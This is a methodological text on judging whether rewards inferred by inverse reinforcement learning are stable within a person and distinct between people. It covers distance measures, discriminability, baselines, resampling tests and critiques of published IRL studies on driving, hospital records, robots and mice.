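Random halves of one recording cover the same period, so the rewards inferred from them differ only because the data are limited and the algorithm may be noisy. Rewards inferred from sessions a week apart can also differ because the person or the circumstances changed. If the rewards from the two sessions differ no more than those from random halves of the same size, there is no evidence of a change.

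The halves must not share data. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cut 50 to 70 seconds of each driver's motorway journey into 50 segments of five seconds. Those segments add up to 250 seconds, so they must overlap, and splitting them at random would put the same moments of driving in both halves. An analyst should split such a recording before cutting it into segments.

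The coverage distribution should pool everyone's transitions, with equal weight for each person. If each pair of rewards had its own distribution, a small within-person distance might only mean that the person's recordings covered few options. For the same reason, the return range should be taken over the same set of policies in every comparison.

### Summarizing a matrix in one number

Bridgeford, Wang and colleagues (2021) propose a statistic suited to this purpose, discriminability, in *Eliminating accidental deviations to minimize generalization error and maximize replicability*. Each comparison uses one reward, a second from the same person and a third from someone else. Discriminability is the share of comparisons in which the first reward is closer to the second than to the third. It is 1 if this is always true, and about 0.5 if the rewards contain no information about who produced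 them. Ten people with two sessions each give 20 × 18 = 360 comparisons.

Discriminability depends only on the order of the distances, so converting from EPIC's scale to the Euclidean STARC scale does not change it. It can also be computed from cross-regret if the analyst scores policies under one reward at a time. Under R2, the reward from P's second session, the policy from P's first session has zero regret and Q's policy has a regret of 1, so P's first session is the closer match. Ties are common with cross-regret because many people may share an optimal policy, and each tie can count as half.

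A stricter statistic, fingerprinting, is the share of people whose two sessions are closer to each other than to anyone else's. *Comparing reliability-based measures of functional connectivity between movie and rest* explains that a person whose second session is the second-closest match counts as a failure, just like one whose second session is the worst match. Bridgeford and colleagues simulated ten people and shifted their second measurements slightly, so that someone else's measurement fell between each person's two. The fingerprinting score dropped by about a factor of ten, although a person's two measurements were still closer to each other, on average, than to other people's.

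Bridgeford and colleagues also warn that a measurement may be repeatable without measuring what it is supposed to. A reward inferred with a mistaken behavioural model can have the same problem.

### Three reference levels

Within-person and between-person entries are easier to interpret next to three other figures, which the analyst should calculate with the same procedure.

Repeated inference on the same data shows how much two rewards can differ when nothing about the person has changed. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. Repeated runs of their algorithm gave rewards with a correlation of about 0.80 for crossing and 0.87 for driving, which correspond to distances of 0.32 and 0.25. They correlated the raw rewards,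 so part of each distance may be harmless shaping. Rewards from two sessions are unlikely to agree more closely than rewards from repeated runs on one session.

Estimates of some individual traits are much noisier than those of the rewards. Kim and colleagues also estimated how far each driver's planning horizon shifts near another car, but on the highway task the reproducibility of this estimate between runs was only 0.17 to 0.28. With reproducibility this low, a low correlation between sessions would not show that drivers had changed.

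Comparing a reward with a shaped copy of itself shows how much distance the procedure gives when the true distance is zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues inferred a reward for an agent in a 15-by-15 grid, drew pairs of differently shaped samples from it and measured the distance between them. The average distance was 0.56 to 0.64 with SRRD and 0.63 to 0.70 with EPIC and DARD. Under those conditions, a distance of 0.6 between two rewards inferred from the same person would not be evidence that they differ. With exact planning, the cross-regret between a reward and its shaped copy is 0, so any other result points to failed training.

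Comparing random rewards shows how much agreement arises by chance, which depends on the number of options. With 100 equally weighted state rewards, 95% of random pairs have an EPIC distance between about 0.63 and 0.77. With three options, a third of random pairs are at most 0.5 apart, and a third share a best option. P's two sessions are also at most 0.5 apart and share a best option, so both findings could easily be coincidences.

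A baseline of purely random numbers may be too low, because an algorithm that favours smooth or simple rewards can infer similar rewards for unrelated people. Running the algorithm on recordings of agents that act at random gives a stricter baseline.

### Resampling people instead of pairs

With 20 rewards, each reward appears in 19 of the 190 pairs. If the inference fails for one session, all 19 entries for that session's reward are wrong. An analyst who treats the pairs as independent will therefore report confidence intervals that are too narrow.

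A better method is to draw ten people at random with replacement, rebuild both matrices from all their sessions, recalculate the summary, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The variation across draws shows how much the result depends on who took part. When a draw includes the same person twice, the analyst should leave out the pairs between the two copies, because they would make different people look too similar. To include the effect of limited recordings, the analyst can also resample whole episodes within each dataset and infer the rewards again.

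A permutation test checks whether the within-person entries are lower than expected by chance. The analyst keeps the first sessions as they are, randomly reassigns the second sessions among people and recalculates the summary. *Individual uniqueness of connectivity gradients is driven by the complexity* used 1,000 such permutations to test whether brain scans could identify people. Having few participants limits how low the p-value can go, because three people allow only six assignments (a minimum of 1/6) and four allow 24 (a minimum of about 0.04).

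### Reading the running example

The example has only three rewards (R1 and R2 from P's two sessions, and R3 from Q), so it can illustrate the interpretation but is too small to support any statistics.

| Pair | Distance | Cross-regret, each direction | Both measures without option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 (within P) | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| R1 and R3 (P and Q) | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| R2 and R3 (P and Q) | 0.866 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 |

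P therefore looks perfectly stable by regret but not by distance. Without option A, P's first session matches Q instead of P's second session. Discriminability for P's two rewards is 0.75 by distance and 1 by cross-regret with A included, and 0.25 by either measure without it.

A researcher could report that A is the best of the three options under the rewards inferred from both of P's sessions, and that B is the best under the reward inferred from Q's session. They could also report that P's two inferred rewards differ on B and C, but only if P's choices provide evidence about those options. The sessions don't establish that P's values are stable, or that P and Q have different values in general. Q has only one session, so the difference between P and Q might be no larger than the difference between two sessions with Q.

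With more people, the pattern across both matrices determines what a report may claim:

| Pattern | What a report may claim |
|---|---|
| Within-person entries are lower on both measures | In this environment, people's rewards and the resulting policies are more alike within people than between them |
| Only within-person cross-regret is lower | The best policy for each person is fairly stable here, but their ranking of other options may not be |
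| Only within-person distance is lower | The rewards contain information about the person, but it does not make the best policy more stable |
| Within-person and between-person entries are equally low | The method gives everyone a similar reward, because people are alike or because its assumptions outweigh the data |
| All entries are close to the level for random rewards | The procedure does not give repeatable rewards, which does not show that anyone's values changed |

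### Identifying agents by their rewards

Nyanhongo and colleagues used a related design to test whether reward distances can identify the agent behind a reward. They gathered many separate sets of trajectories from each agent and obtained a reward for each set. They labelled 70% of the rewards by agent and classified each of the others by a vote among its nearest labelled neighbours. They repeated this 200 times.

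The rewards were either written by hand, with random shaping added in some domains, or inferred by one of three IRL algorithms: maximum entropy IRL, AIRL or Preferential-Trajectory IRL (PTIRL). Each algorithm used five trajectories from the agent in question per run.

Four of the seven domains were simulations, in which the researchers created ten agents with different policies or abilities and gathered 100 sets of trajectories from each. Two more used recordings, one of people in three skill groups playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge and the other of robot-arm tasks performed by one human expert, a mix of people or a machine. The last used MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The table shows accuracy for AIRL rewards, with a plain Pearson distance between raw rewards for comparison.

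| Domain | Groups | Guessing the largest group | Raw rewards | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 10 | 10% | 82.3% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| Bouncing balls | 10 | 10% | 41.2% | 46.1% | 49.8% | 56.3% |
| Drone combat | 10 | 10% | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| StarCraft II | 10 | 10% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3 | 33% | 68.2% | 71.4% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
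| Robot-arm tasks | 3 | 33% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| Hospital records | 5 | 46% | 56.5% | 60.7% | 57.6% | 63.3% |

SRRD was the most accurate method in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward source. Average accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher with SRRD than with the raw comparison, and about 3 points higher with EPIC. SRRD's gain ranged from 2 points in several cases to 26 for PTIRL rewards in drone combat. Canonicalization helped, but the raw rewards already contained most of the information that identified the agents.

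The researchers report that SRRD was significantly better than the raw comparison in all 28 combinations and better than EPIC in 22. They treated the 200 repetitions as independent in their significance tests. If each repetition reshuffled the same rewards, the tests overstate how certain the smaller differences are.

The hospital result is weaker than it looks. The groups are five disease categories, not individual patients, and the largest contains 187 of the 409 patients. If the rewards are spread across the groups in the same proportions as the patients, always guessing the largest group would be right 46% of the time, compared with about 60% for SRRD. The states are lists of diagnoses, and the groups come from keywords in each patient's first diagnosis, so a classifier may recognize a disease from the states and learn little about anyone's goals. Because the actions are treatments, the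 rewards may also describe the doctors' decisions better than the patients' preferences.

Identifying an agent is easier than showing that its reward is stable, because identification depends only on relative distance. If every within-person distance were 0.60 and every between-person distance were 0.65, a nearest-neighbour method could identify everyone, although a distance of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28 between two rewards from the same person. The classifier in the four simulations also had about 70 labelled rewards per agent and used at least ten neighbours for each classification, whereas an analyst with two sessions per person has only one labelled reward per person.

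The simulated agents also followed fixed policies in an unchanging environment. The experiment therefore measures how well the method works with limited data, but it cannot show whether a person's reward stays the same from week to week.

Tuning also helped, because Nyanhongo and colleagues chose the discount factor that gave the best classification on the training data, which may not be the one that best describes the agents. PTIRL goes further by building differences between agents into the rewards. It compares each agent's trajectories with ten from other agents and looks for a reward that favours the agent's own, so it is unsuitable for testing whether people differ.

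### When one dataset contains several goals

A dataset can contain demonstrations from people with different goals, or from one person whose goal changes. Multi-intention IRL divides such data into groups and infers a reward for each group. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group trajectories by similarity of movement before inferring any rewards. They tested their method on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations of each intended behaviour, and measured the EPIC distance between each group's reward and the true one. They learned the rewards with two algorithms, AIRL and the imitation method GAIL.

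| Robot | Grouping of demonstrations | Distance with AIRL | Distance with GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | Perfect | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | Perfect | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Hopper | Perfect | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Walker2d | Mostly correct | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Reacher | Two groups for each goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Correct grouping did not guarantee a good reward. In Hopper, the method sorted every demonstration correctly, but the AIRL rewards correlated with the true rewards at only about 0.36, and the GAIL rewards had almost no correlation with them. An analyst with human data could also separate people into sensible groups and still describe each group's goals badly.

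Reacher had six true goals, but the method found 12 groups because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. Each group's inferred reward penalized the other elbow position, although the true reward depends only on the distance between the fingertip and the target. When Mone and colleagues combined the two rewards for each goal by taking the higher value at each point, the average distance from the true reward fell from 0.71 to 0.54 with AIRL.

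The same mistake is possible with people. Two people may want the same thing but go about it differently, and an analyst with no true reward to check against could mistake the difference in method for a difference in values. Cross-regret can make this worse, because the reward inferred from one person may penalize the other's method and so assign a loss to it. Mone and colleagues measured how far each group's reward was from the true reward, not how far the groups' rewards were from each other, so their results do not show how often this happens.

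Goals can also change within a session. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) analysed ten thirsty mice that explored a labyrinth in the dark for seven hours and could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. The model found that the mice switched between three intentions, consistent with those an earlier method had found.

If a person switches between goals, a single reward inferred from each session mixes them. Two sessions can then yield different rewards even if the goals stayed the same, because the person divided their time differently. The analyst can instead infer one reward per goal in each session and match the most similar rewards across sessions. Picking the best matches makes any two sessions look more alike, so pairs of sessions from different people need the same matching.

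### Are larger clusters more likely to be right?

The maze experiment allows a small test of Gleave and colleagues' suggestion that larger clusters of rewards deserve more trust. The distances of the four learned rewards from the true reward limit how far apart those rewards can be.

By the triangle inequality, the regression and preference rewards are at most 0.083 apart under mixed coverage. Each AIRL reward is at least 0.34 from both of them, and the two AIRL rewards are at least 0.49 from each other. With a threshold of 0.2, only the regression and preference rewards cluster together. These are the two that produced good policies, as Gleave and colleagues would predict.

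This support is limited because the regression and preference rewards came from data labelled with the true reward, which an analyst of human behaviour does not have. The two rewards inferred from behaviour were both poor, but they also disagreed with each other, which an analyst could have taken as a warning.

The same data provides a counterexample when the coverage distribution is changed to random coverage. The hand-written Mirage reward is then at most 0.086 from the regression and preference rewards, so the largest cluster has three members, including Mirage, which produces terrible policies. Clustering cannot detect a reward's errors on transitions that the coverage distribution leaves out.

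Cluster size also depends on what the analyst includes. Ten runs of the same algorithm can form a cluster of ten, but they share every assumption and should count once. Closely related algorithms add little more. Kim and colleagues compared standard AIRL with their modified version and found a correlation of about 0.75 between the two methods' rewards on the road-crossing task, only slightly below the correlation between repeated runs of either method.

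Evidence from outside IRL is more useful here. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared rewards inferred from the behaviour of mice with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in signalling reward, and found a correlation of around 0.3. The correlation is modest, and dopamine does not directly record what an animal wants, but the dopamine measurements do not depend on the algorithm's assumptions.

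### Evidence from people and animals

No study of people or animals appears to have published within-person and between-person matrices of inferred rewards across sessions. Such rewards may not be very stable, since Kim and colleagues cite research showing that individual characteristics estimated from laboratory tasks often have limited stability across sessions. Their own comparisons of rewards use repeated runs and different methods on the same recordings, so they do not measure changes over time.

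*An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* tested whether a person's inferred goals carry over to new conditions. Eight people guided a cursor to a target. The researchers inferred how each person traded effort against reward in a simple version of the task, then used that trade-off to predict the person's behaviour in two harder versions. To compare people, one could also predict each person's behaviour from the other seven people's trade-offs.

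Research on reaching movements suggests that people can be too similar to tell apart. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used one person's inferred goals to predict the arm movements of a second person, the only other one tested. The errors were of the same order of magnitude for both people. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a single set of goals, which changes during the movement, could accurately predict the movements of all its participants. If everyone has nearly the same reward, discriminability will be close to 0.5 even if each person is perfectly stable. Low discriminability is therefore evidence of instability only if the within-person distances are also large.

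In the driving study, by contrast, most drivers' inferred rewards favoured keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, while the importance of speed, comfort and the effect on other drivers varied from person to person. Each reward came from about a minute of driving, so without repeated inferences for the same driver, it is unclear how much of this variation reflects lasting preferences.

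In the study of pilots described at the start, the rewards inferred from two largely separate sets of experts were similar. *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports correlations above 0.91 when the share of the data that counts as expert varies from 10% to 50%, but this is weaker evidence because the larger sets contain the smaller ones. Inferring a reward from the least skilled pilots in the same way would show whether the method can produce a different reward.
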